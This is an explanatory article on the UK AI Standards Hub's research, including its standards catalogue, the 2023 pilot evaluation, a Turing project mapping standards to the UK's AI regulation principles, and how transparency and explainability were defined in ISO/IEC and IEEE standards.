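# The UK AI Standards Hub's research on standards for trustworthy AI

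## What research has the AI Standards Hub published, and who wrote it?

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that catalogues technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), trains people to use and write them, and publishes research about them. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, led the partnership from its launch in October 2022 until 2026. The other founders were the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The Hub's research consists of blog posts, workshop write-ups, database entries and a few full reports. Its website also lists much work by other people, so readers have to check who wrote each item.

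### How standards come about, and why governments want them

A standard is a document of requirements, recommendations or definitions for common use, agreed by consensus within a recognised body. It might define a term such as "bias", give steps for managing risk, or specify how to test a system's accuracy. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

Standards development organisations (SDOs) write these documents. The most active in AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on what government safety institutes could add to the process. ISO and IEC are private organisations made up of national delegations with equal votes, and BSI represents the UK in both. The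 participants in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) are instead engineers and companies, disproportionately American, while governments largely drive the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Europe's own SDOs include CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

An ISO or IEC standard begins as a proposal from a member. If the other members approve it, a committee of experts writes a draft, national bodies gather public comments (BSI does so through an online portal), and the delegations vote on a final text. The organisation then publishes the standard, and the committee typically revises it every five years, though it can start sooner. Standards are usually sold, because royalties help pay for the organisation's work, so a researcher who wants to know what 50 of them require may have to buy most of them.

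Governments use standards to supply detail that laws and policies leave open. *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a UK government strategy for digital standards, adds that they ease trade and can adapt to new technology more readily than legislation. Their advantage in adapting is less certain for AI, because the ISO and IEC process is slow, according to the 2024 policy brief, and a five-year revision cycle is long in a field that changes within months.

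A voluntary standard can also acquire legal weight. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* describes how governments may consult SDOs, oversee their procedures, refer to their standards in law, or write binding "standards" of their own that hardly differ from regulation. The European Union ties standards to its AI Act. Leone de Castris (2025) explains in *AI Governance around the world* that companies may ignore the European harmonised standards, but those that adopt them gain a presumption of conformity with specific requirements of the Act. In the UK, a 2023 white paper gave regulators five broad principles to interpret in their own fields. In *AI Standards Hub research update*, Thomas presents standards as existing guidance that those regulators could draw on.

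### The partnership and its promise

According to AIhub's *AI Standards Hub* (2022), the Turing, BSI and NPL would pilot the Hub as part of the government's national AI strategy. Before the launch, they held six roundtables with companies, regulators, civil society groups and standards experts, and surveyed more than 300 people. The Hub reported in its launch post that every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them so far. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then provided about £1.3 million in seed funding for a pilot that ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and the partners contributed staff and resources in kind.

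The AI Standards Hub organised its activities under four pillars. The observatory holds searchable libraries of standards and policy documents, the community pillar runs events and forums, and the training pillar offers online courses. The fourth pillar is research and analysis. The Hub committed to studying strategic questions about AI standards, and gave landscape surveys, gap analyses and policy recommendations as examples of this work. A landscape survey identifies the standards that exist or are being prepared on a subject, and a gap analysis compares what they cover with what is needed.

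### The publications

The Hub produced two research reports and 16 blog posts during its pilot, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023). The evaluation's list of achievements does not give the reports' titles. Staff at all three partners and invited guests wrote the blog posts, many of which were introductory. The AI Standards Hub's anniversary review lists the five most popular posts of the first year. One covered ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, and two covered ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for organisations that use AI. The other two covered the EU AI Act and international trends in governance.

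Some posts report research in progress at the Turing. In an early 2024 update, Thomas described a project to match standards to the white paper's five principles and announced a full report. In another post, Arcangelo Leone de Castris compared nine jurisdictions, from Brazil to the US, and warned that sorting them into "soft" and "hard" regulators oversimplifies, since every country mixes the two (AI Standards Hub blog). The Hub also held a workshop on transparency and explainability, but its purpose was to gather comments for ISO and IEC drafts.

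Rosamund Powell and colleagues at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) wrote a longer report, *Towards Secure AI*, on AI cybersecurity and international standards. The Hub lists it among its research items. The overlap between the Hub and CETaS is partly in staff, since Powell worked in the Turing's public policy programme before she joined CETaS, according to the AI Standards Hub staff page.

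The Alan Turing Institute has also published a series of country profiles. According to its record for the EU volume, *AI governance around the world* (2025), each profile applies the same framework to one jurisdiction, describing its aims, definitions, main policies and standardisation system, and draws only on primary sources such as laws and national strategies. In the UK profile, published in January 2026, Leone de Castris asks whether the country's sector-led approach could serve as a blueprint for others, and analyses its aims and key policy initiatives, according to Influence's *January AI policy update* (2026). Influence does not report an answer. The method is better suited to describing policies than to answering that question, because official documents are good evidence of what a government intends but weak evidence of whether regulators or companies have acted on it.

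Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann, who led the Turing's work on the Hub, published their general account of the subject with UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, on 15 March 2024. The title, "Enabling AI Governance and Innovation through Standards", gives the thesis. They treat standards broadly, as "a variety of rules and norms in everyday use", and classify them by purpose into five types:

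- foundational and terminology standards, which give people a shared vocabulary;
- process and management standards, which tell an organisation how to run its work;
- measurement standards, which concern how to quantify a property;
- product testing and performance standards, which concern how to test a system or how well it must do;
- interface and networking standards, which let systems work together.

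Others have used the classification. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* adopts it, but merges measurement with product testing because the two overlap for advanced AI, and uses it to identify where standards are less developed. As of 2024, SDOs had concentrated on terminology and had begun to address management processes, but measurement, testing and interfaces needed more work. This order is awkward for buyers and regulators because a management standard can show that a company follows a sensible procedure without showing how its product performs.

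The Hub also keeps a research database, which works as a library and includes work from outside the Hub. At the end of the pilot it held 71 publications, compared with the Hub's own two reports. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reviews existing and planned standards, assesses their coverage and identifies gaps, which is the kind of study the Hub promised under its research pillar. The *Report of TWG AI* (2021), a landscape of AI standards, comes from the European project StandICT. The same research listing includes the CETaS report, a paper on the EU's AI standards and a study by Mozilla's Insights team.

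| Work | Kind of document | Author | Publisher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot output | 2 reports, 16 blog posts | Hub partners and guests | Hub | October 2022 to March 2023 |
| Update on the mapping project | Blog post | Thomas (Turing) | Hub | Early 2024 |
| Comparison of nine jurisdictions | Blog series | Leone de Castris (Turing) | Hub | Undated |
| "Enabling AI Governance and Innovation through Standards" | Article | Thomas and Ostmann (Turing) | UNESCO | March 2024 |
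| *Towards Secure AI* | Research report | Powell and colleagues, CETaS | CETaS (Turing) | March 2024 |
| EU country profile | Report | Leone de Castris | Turing | August 2025 |
| UK country profile | Report | Leone de Castris | Turing | January 2026 |
| *Report of TWG AI* | Landscape review | StandICT | Outside body | May 2021 |
| *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* | Gap analysis | ENISA | Outside body | Before the EU AI Act became law |

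Dates in the Hub's library need checking against the original publisher. One copy of its entry for the *Report of TWG AI* gives the publication date as 2 September 2026 and another gives 19 May 2024, but the report appeared on the research repository Zenodo on 20 May 2021. The Hub's page for *Standards for AI governance*, which Peter Cihon wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI in April 2019, gives May 2024. A reader who trusted these dates would mistake a survey from before ISO/IEC 42001 for a current one.

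Of the work promised under the research pillar, the Hub itself did the most on the first item, the standards landscape. The fullest gap analyses on its site came from CETaS and ENISA, and the policy recommendations were planned for the end of the mapping project. Funding may partly explain this. The partners told Taylor and colleagues that the six-month pilot and doubts about later funding had made it harder to set long-term goals, and DSIT wanted them to find a wider range of funders.

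### The standards database

The Hub's best-known product is its catalogue of standards, which much of its research draws on. Participants in the early workshops had complained that they could not tell which standards existed or which applied to them. At launch, the catalogue held nearly 300 standards from 15 standards development organisations, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*. Each standard has a page listing its issuing committee, stage of development (pre-draft, draft or published), topic and type, and whether it applies to all sectors or to one. Users can filter for drafts open to comment and for documents that are free to read.

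The catalogue held 346 standards at the end of the pilot and 354 after a full year. Of those 354, 212 were specific to AI. The other 142, or 40%, covered broader matters that are relevant to AI, such as data and IT governance, so any claim that "over 350 AI standards" existed in 2023 depends on a broad definition. The total also includes drafts and pre-draft projects, some of which may never be published. It rises both when Hub staff find an older document and when an SDO starts a new one, so the drop from roughly 50 additions in the first six months to eight in the next six is weak evidence about the pace of standardisation.

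The Hub's published totals stop at its first anniversary. In *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, Khullar announced that the AI-specific entries would also appear in a collection of tools run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, with more than 870 items, gives a later indication of scale. ISO, IEC and ITU proposed it at a summit in India in October 2024, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. It includes "related technical publications" as well as standards, so the difference between 354 and 870 does not measure growth.

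A catalogue entry records that a standard on explainability exists, sometimes summarises it, and links to a page where readers can buy or download the text. It takes further work to find out whether the standard is specific enough to test a system against, or whether any company uses it. The Hub planned to add a feature linking individual standards to legislation and regulatory requirements, and the mapping project took on a version of that task by hand.

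### The 2023 evaluation

DSIT commissioned an independent review of the pilot from Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy. Taylor and colleagues wrote the report, which is dated July 2023, and DSIT published it that October. They drew mainly on a survey of Hub users, 16 structured interviews, a questionnaire to the partners and DSIT, and the partners' monitoring reports and other materials. DSIT, which had paid for the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews.

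The survey drew 29 responses from 869 account holders, or 3.3%. Taylor and colleagues warn that with so few people a small change in numbers produces a large change in percentages, and that users who had lost interest were less likely to reply. The headline finding, that nearly 70% thought the Hub was helping the UK's AI community to engage with standards, rests on 17 people out of 25. The report also prints one survey statement, about the UK having an internationally recognised voice, twice with different results: 67% agreement among 24 respondents and 56% among 25. One of these results may belong to a different statement whose wording was lost in editing. DSIT's *AI Standards Hub* page repeats the 67% figure without giving the number of respondents.

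The interviews are more informative because they show what people valued. Interviewees found the world of standards "impenetrable" and "excessively political", and they praised the Hub for helping them find their way around it. The Hub also set up a forum for regulators, which 71 people from 25 regulatory bodies joined.

Very little of the evaluation bears on the research. Respondents ranked community and collaboration first among the four pillars. The favourable judgement of the research, that it had produced novel insights likely to shape decisions on AI governance, comes from the partners who carried it out. None of the evaluation's main sources was an outside review of the two reports, so it offers no independent check on their methods or conclusions. It does record that users next wanted work on how standards relate to regulation and other forms of governance. It covers the period only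 up to spring 2023, before the mapping update, *Towards Secure AI* and the country profiles.

### The change of leadership in 2026

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) joined the partnership in March 2026. UKAS assesses the organisations that test, inspect and certify products and systems, so it brought expertise in checking whether people comply with a standard. The Hub had also scheduled a global summit in Glasgow for that month, and NPL was setting up a new centre for AI measurement.

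The Turing then gave up the lead. The AI Standards Hub said on its website that the Institute was moving to a new mission, AI for national resilience, and that NPL and BSI would run the Hub's next phase. Separately, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* had called for clearer focus, stronger governance and better value for money at the Institute. Ostmann had by then moved to the London School of Economics, according to his biography on the Hub's summit page. In its June 2026 strategy, the government still names the Hub as a means of helping people take part in SDOs.

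On 23 November 2026 the website showed only the transition notice, which said the Hub would "reopen soon" but gave no date. Readers can still find the EU country profile and the StandICT report on Zenodo, *Towards Secure AI* on the CETaS site, and the evaluation on the government's website. Until the Hub's site returns, they have to rely on archived copies of its blog posts, including the account of how the mapping project worked.

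## How did Turing researchers match standards to the UK's AI regulation principles?

The five principles in the 2023 white paper have no statutory force. The UK government expected existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write guidance on them, and suggested that technical standards could supply some of the detail. The Turing's mapping project aimed to identify which standards could help with each principle. The team explained its method and held webinars, but it does not appear to have published the full report it announced.

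### Five principles and a shortage of expertise

The white paper defines each principle in a sentence or two. The UK government's first guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), lists standards to consider for most of them.

| Principle | What it means | Standards listed in the 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | AI systems work reliably, securely and safely throughout their life, and organisations keep identifying and managing risks | 4 |
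| Appropriate transparency and explainability | The relevant people receive appropriate information about a system and can understand how it reaches decisions | 3 |
| Fairness | Systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes | 4 |
| Accountability and governance | Organisations oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of accountability | 4 |
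| Contestability and redress | Where appropriate, people can contest a harmful decision or outcome | 0 |

Six of these 15 standards were still in development at the time. The government also suggested ISO/IEC 22989, on terminology, and ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, for all five principles. The white paper mentions technical standards under every principle except contestability and redress. It also says that the government's approach will not create new routes to redress at this stage, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system has to rely on existing routes.

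In its 2024 guidance, the government advised regulators to map which standards could help companies understand the principles, and to cite those standards. Many regulators were poorly placed to do this. The white paper acknowledges possible gaps in their expertise, including on the "development, use and applicability of technical standards".

Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) had already interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and sectors for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a Turing report that the government's Office for AI commissioned. The interviewees described limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination between regulators, difficulty managing organisational change, and tight resources. They wanted a shared vocabulary for AI and a map of its uses, risks and regulatory gaps. The report's main proposal was a common hub, separate from the AI Standards Hub, where regulators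 could pool expertise.

Those findings concern AI in general, not standards specifically. Thomas makes the more specific claim that regulators' awareness of standards was "still low", but cites no survey for it. The white paper makes the claim plausible. A lack of resources, at least, has remained a problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* covers a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 at which regulators called for more funding and closer cooperation. At least 13 regulators have remits that touch on AI.

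### The method

The researchers first examined how the white paper defines each principle and how the principles support or obstruct one another. Thomas gives the example of transparency, which helps accountability but may conflict with security. If a bank publishes how its fraud detection model works, customers can challenge its decisions more easily, but fraudsters can also learn how to avoid detection. The 2024 guidance contains a similar warning but also describes transparency as necessary for the other four principles.

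The researchers then compared the white paper's definitions with existing law and guidance. Fairness already has several legal meanings in the UK. The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination, while the Data Protection Act 2018 covers how organisations handle personal data. A standard on statistical bias might therefore help a company comply with the Equality Act but hardly help it comply with the Data Protection Act. Regulators also define safety differently, because the risks in their sectors differ.

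The team then ran a keyword search to find relevant standards, though Thomas does not list the keywords or name the collection they searched. Some screening was hard to avoid, because checking all 354 entries in the Hub's catalogue against the five principles would have meant 1,770 comparisons.

The team then classified the relationship between each selected standard and the principles in four ways:

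- whether the standard is directly or indirectly relevant to the principle;
- whether its effect on the principle is positive or negative;
- whether it covers what the principle requires fully or partially;
- whether it gives requirements or recommendations.

The last distinction follows the wording of standards. An organisation must meet every applicable requirement before it can claim to conform to a standard, but it can depart from a recommendation. The researchers looked at each standard's "descriptive" content (presumably its definitions and explanations) and its "prescriptive" content (presumably its instructions).

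Finally, the team added case studies of some significant standards to examine how people could use them in practice. The full report was to combine both kinds of evidence, discuss trends and gaps, and end with recommendations.

### A worked example: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 shows how the four classifications work. What follows is an illustration and not the Turing team's result.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, was the first international management system standard for AI. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes the standard's method as "Plan-Do-Check-Act". An organisation plans how it will manage AI, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. An annex to the standard lists controls on matters such as AI policies and internal organisation. A bank might adopt the standard to manage a system that approves loans, and a regulator might want to know how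 this relates to accountability and governance.

ISO/IEC 42001 is directly relevant because it deals with how an organisation governs its AI. Its effect is positive, since a bank that has assigned responsibility for the loan system is easier to hold to account. Its coverage is partial because the white paper calls for clear accountability across the whole life of a system, which may involve a developer, a supplier and the bank. The standard applies to one organisation at a time and cannot determine which of the three is legally responsible for a bad decision. It consists of requirements, and organisations can obtain certification against it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts these requirements with the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing the impact of AI systems.

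ISO/IEC 42001 is only indirectly relevant to fairness, because a bank can follow a careful process and still end up with a system that wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group than from another. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* treats this as a general limit of management system standards. The government's suggestion that ISO/IEC 42001 could support all five principles is defensible, but it doesn't distinguish direct from indirect relevance. The Turing's four classifications would, which is a good argument for its approach over a plain list.

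### The webinars and the missing report

Thomas announced that the team would present interim findings on 29 February 2024 at a webinar for BridgeAI, a programme that helps British businesses adopt AI. Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* lists the Turing and BSI among the organisations that deliver the programme. According to the AI Standards Hub's notice, *Innovate UK BridgeAI*, the webinar would give an overview of AI standards and examine in depth how companies could use them to satisfy the principles. The webinar was aimed at businesses developing or adopting AI, whereas Thomas had presented the project mainly as help for regulators.

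The second webinar took place on 27 March. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Operationalising the UK's AI regulation principles* (2024), Turing researchers were to explain their method and show which standards could support the principles, and where. Thomas would then chair a panel with speakers from DSIT, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), BSI and the Oxford Internet Institute. The Hub later released a recording and still described the research as "ongoing" in its newsletter. Its written notices don't give the number of standards the team had classified or the gaps it had found.

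No final report appears to have followed by early December 2026. No copy has turned up elsewhere, but a quiet release on the Hub's website is hard to rule out because the site is closed. The project's counts, gaps and recommendations are therefore unknown, so it can't be used as evidence that standards cover one principle well and another badly.

In December 2024, nine months after the Turing's second webinar, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) held its own *Standardising AI Webinar*. The DRCF brings together the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom. Regulators evidently still thought it worth covering two basic questions: what types of standards and frameworks exist, including ISO/IEC 42001, and how organisations might use them alongside existing regulation.

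### Weaknesses in the method

A keyword search finds only the standards that use the expected words. For example, a search built around AI terms could easily miss ISO 10002, a general standard on customer satisfaction. Its guidelines on handling complaints matter to anyone who wants to contest an AI decision. Such omissions are most worrying for contestability and redress, where the government listed no specific standards. Publishing the search terms would let others check whether a gap there is real or reflects the choice of keywords.

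Coverage is even harder to judge, because a researcher can't say that a standard "fully" covers a principle without a complete account of what the principle requires, and the white paper deliberately leaves that to each regulator. A standard might satisfy the FCA's idea of fairness but not an equality regulator's. Two careful people could also disagree about how well the same standard covers a principle. Researchers often deal with this by having two people classify each item separately and reporting how often they agree, but Thomas does not mention such a check.

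*An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024), a paper on matching standards to the EU AI Act, argues that such mappings need to be transparent and auditable. It also recommends using open standards as far as possible so that outsiders can inspect the work. Inspection is difficult when readers have to buy most of the standards, which makes a written reason for each classification more valuable.

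A mapping can also mislead even when its details are accurate. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), most comparisons match one document's controls with another's and give too little attention to deeper differences, such as the documents' legal status and whom or what they govern. Where those differences matter, a mapping can fail "silently". The Turing team's comparison with existing law should have revealed some legal problems of this kind. The team's four classifications are less likely to reveal a mismatch between a principle about outcomes and a standard about procedures.

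*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes process-based standards, which set out steps for an organisation to follow, from outcome-based standards, which set a level of performance that a system has to reach. Both can contain requirements. In the loan example, ISO/IEC 42001 would get the stricter label, "requirements", even though it sets no limit on how unequal the bank's decisions may be. A fifth classification, for process or outcome, would have shown this.

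Even a perfect mapping would show only what standards contain, not whether they work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) rates several AI governance instruments on seven dimensions. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 "Strong" on three of them, but "None" for impact and "Partial" for measurement. The paper argues for independent certification, and its ratings are also judgements about documents because they come from desk research. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of errors, complaints or successful legal challenges at companies that adopted a standard with the number at similar companies that did not. Nothing in Thomas's description suggests that the Turing team planned such a comparison.

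### Two other reviews of the landscape

Without the Turing's results, the nearest substitutes are broader surveys. One comes from ASCET, a US programme that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with the standards body ASTM International. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) summarises this survey of existing standards and strategic documents, which was published in March 2026. The survey found that standards were lacking, insufficient or fragmented on three subjects: bias in AI systems, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI and interpret its outputs. It recommends, among other things, a more agile way of developing standards and separate priorities for each sector.

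Several standards can exist on a subject without giving a company enough to work with. The UK guidance lists four standards under fairness, as many as under any other principle, yet ASCET still counts bias as a gap. ASCET's scan is limited as evidence for Britain, however, because it was meant to guide work that would advance American leadership in AI and did not examine the UK principles. ASCET supplies the full report only on request, and ANSI, a partner in the programme, does not explain in its summary how the researchers selected standards or decided what counted as a gap.

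Schiff's study is larger and its data are easier to trace. He analysed 517 entries from the AI Standards Hub's database, sorting them by sector, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, IEEE and ITU were among the most active bodies, with more than 50 standards efforts each. The number of distinct standards is below 517 because the database lists some versions separately (one IEEE standard appears three times). Some entries lack data, particularly those for pre-draft standards. He also acknowledges that the Hub's categories overlap.

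From this and a wide reading of the literature, Schiff describes five difficulties:

- concepts such as fairness are contested and resist technical definition;
- most standards are voluntary;
- organisations struggle to choose among so many of them;
- the technology changes faster than committees can revise their texts;
- countries and interest groups have trouble agreeing.

The counts support the third point best. They show many standards on overlapping subjects, but a tally by topic cannot show that companies feel overwhelmed or treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise. For those claims, Schiff relies on other people's research and argument.

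His analysis cannot be used to check the Hub's coverage independently, because any standard missing from the Hub's database is also missing from his figures. He also does not relate the standards to the UK principles. Of the three projects, only the Turing's was designed to help British regulators identify which standards are relevant to each principle.

### Relying on standards while regulation is unsettled

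The principles remain at the centre of the UK's approach. Mondaq's *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* observes that standards are filling the gaps while businesses wait for detailed guidance. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal position "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and urged the government to introduce an AI Bill and create a new regulator. The deadline for a response passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

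At the AI Standards Hub's Global Summit in Glasgow in March 2026, speakers discussed how far standards can help in the meantime. White reports in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that the answer varied by place. Some European organisations said they could not comply properly with the EU AI Act because the promised standards were late. American organisations, with no general federal law on AI, were relying on NIST's voluntary framework to help them deal with differing state laws.

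Ostmann, formerly of the Turing, said that standards help companies comply with regulation and can also do things that regulation cannot. Sara Rendtorff-Smith of the OECD called them "quiet infrastructure" for innovation, but warned that fragmented rules would raise costs and make it harder for companies to deploy AI across borders. David Bell, director of standards policy at BSI, which makes standards, said that AI was testing the standards system "like nothing else ever has" and that the way people work on standards had to change.

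Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, described a problem also found throughout the ISO/IEC 42001 example: standards describe what good looks like, but "they don't tell you how to measure good".

The non-profit Partnership on AI ran a workshop with NPL at the summit on AI assurance, which means testing and certifying AI systems and the organisations behind them. Pratt writes in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that rigid standards risk becoming obsolete, and that formal ISO work on guidance for AI agents was still in early planning. Participants thought standards for the evaluation process might adapt better, provided trusted assessors applied them.

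Low demand for assurance was another difficulty. In the workshop's polls, 52% of attendees named it as one of the biggest gaps. When the organisers asked what would increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer. All the respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on assurance, so the poll is better evidence of what specialists want than of what companies would accept.

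## What did the Hub's work on transparency and explainability find?

The Hub covered transparency and explainability at two events rather than in a formal study. A webinar in December 2022 introduced three standards on the subject, and a workshop in January 2023 proposed new definitions for two of those standards, which were still drafts. The events showed that standards bodies use the same words for different things, so a company can meet one body's definition of transparency or explainability but not another's.

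### Three standards with different purposes

The webinar took place on 8 December. Most of the speakers were helping to write the standards they described, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2022).

| Standard | What it contains | Who applies it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 (published) | Requirements for transparency, graded by level | Designers, manufacturers and operators of autonomous systems | Users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses |
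| ISO/IEC 12792 (then a draft) | A common list of information to consider disclosing | Any organisation involved with an AI system | Customers, users, auditors, regulators and society |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (then a draft) | Guidance on methods of explaining AI systems | Mainly those who develop, supply or assess AI systems | Developers, users, auditors, regulators and people affected by decisions |

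The AI Standards Hub's *Event review* also records a presentation on the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which helps public bodies tell people how they use algorithmic tools. The Standard is a government template, so it is a "standard" in a different sense from the texts agreed in standards development organisations.

ISO/IEC 12792 sorts information into four parts, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025), the European edition of the final text, lists as the system's context, the system itself, the models inside it and the datasets. For a lending system, these would include its effects on consumers, its intended and precluded uses, the type of algorithm and the origin of the training data. A bank that builds on another company's model can refer to that company's documentation. Not every item applies in every case, and an organisation may weigh the benefits and drawbacks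 of each disclosure, so two banks could both follow the list and publish very different amounts.

TS 6254 covers the narrower question of how people can understand a system's behaviour. The final text (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single decision, and models that people can read directly from opaque ones that they can only analyse afterwards. The best method depends on the audience. A developer fixing a fault needs to know how the system works internally, while a loan applicant gets more use from an explanation of things they can control.

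### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE 7001 is the only one of the three that sets levels for an assessor to check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described a draft they helped write in *IEEE P7001*. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the stakeholder. The draft defines explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

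An assessor gives a system a separate level, from 0 to 5, for each of the five audiences. The table shows simplified versions of the draft's levels for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency | No transparency |
| 1 | A manual describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the surroundings before and during an accident |
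| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A timed log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | The robot can explain why it just did something | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can say what it would do in a hypothetical situation | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
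| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another, but the users' levels do not, so a designer can offer the simulation without the written manual. Winfield and colleagues apply the scheme to a fictional robot teddy bear, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the three expert audiences.

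A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. The drafters wrote that calling a system "compliant" without listing its levels would therefore be misleading. They wanted an assessment of ethical risks to determine which levels a particular system should reach. They also set some levels beyond what most systems could do in 2021, including those that require answers to "why" and "what if" questions. Each level tests whether a feature is present, which is easier to check than whether anyone understands the information it provides.

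### The workshop's definitions

On 11 January 2023, 21 people from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities met for an afternoon at the Turing. Adam Leon Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were working on the ISO/IEC drafts, guided the discussion. Participants needed no experience of standards, and people who had attended the webinar got priority, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2023). The findings reflect the opinions of a small, self-selected group.

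They spent most of the time revising the draft definitions. The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* records four proposals:

- transparency is the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about relevant aspects of a system;
- interpretability is how easily a stakeholder can grasp, in good time, a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working as it should, and how different inputs could change the outcome;
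- explainability, under the label "policy", is the ability to give stakeholders "concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information" beyond the system's results;
- explainability, under the label "algorithms", is a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" in good time, so that people can scrutinise it.

The two meanings of explainability differ greatly. A company could meet the policy definition by providing documents about how it developed the system, a statement of the system's limitations, or even basic training in algorithms for non-specialists. None of these would explain why the system made a particular decision.

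Participants considered replacing "faithful" with "truthful" but preferred "faithful". They also noted that some definitions of transparency involve full disclosure, which can give people more information than they can understand.

The disagreements continued on the Hub's forum, where comments were open until 1 February. One commenter argued that "truthful" demanded more than "faithful", because it meant making the facts apparent as well as representing them honestly. Smith provisionally changed the word to "truthful", although the posted text still says "faithful". Another commenter wanted "trustworthy", which Smith said was very hard to define. A third proposed that a model is interpretable only if experts can predict its output fairly easily from its input, and that explainability means analysing an opaque model afterwards. Smith promised to pass this on but suspected that the committee's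 experts would find exceptions.

A commenter found the labels "policy" and "algorithms" too narrow, and asked why transparency and interpretability had no policy definition. Smith agreed to replace "algorithms" with "AI system" and to raise the "policy" label with ISO/IEC.

The Hub planned to send a final version to the working group responsible for both drafts. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) report in *Explainability in AI Policies* that the workshop led to a written contribution to the committee. Smith was the expert who guided the workshop.

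### What ISO and IEC published

The final versions of both documents came out in 2025, TS 6254 in September and ISO/IEC 12792 in November, nearly three years after the workshop. ISO/IEC (2025) sells the 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 for 181 Swiss francs. CEN and CENELEC adopted it without changes, which obliged their members, including the UK's, to adopt it too. The British version is BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025). The standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only if the EU also cites it in its Official Journal.

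The workshop had little influence on the final definition of transparency, which ISO/IEC 12792 takes from ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard published in 2022, before the workshop met. Under this definition, a system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders". The definition uses the single word "appropriate" where the workshop had five adjectives, and it does not require the information to be faithful or understandable.

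TS 6254 uses the same definition, except that the information must be "communicated", not just "made available". A bank that puts a document on an obscure web page has made it available but has hardly communicated it to a borrower. The same committee published both versions within about two months.

TS 6254 defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This is closer to the workshop's definition of interpretability than to either of its definitions of explainability. The committee acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and chooses not to distinguish explainability from interpretability. It also excludes transparency and AI literacy from explainability, so the training that the workshop's policy definition allowed does not count. IEEE 7001 instead treats explainability as a kind of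 transparency. BSI added to the confusion by announcing TS 6254 under the name "Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent".

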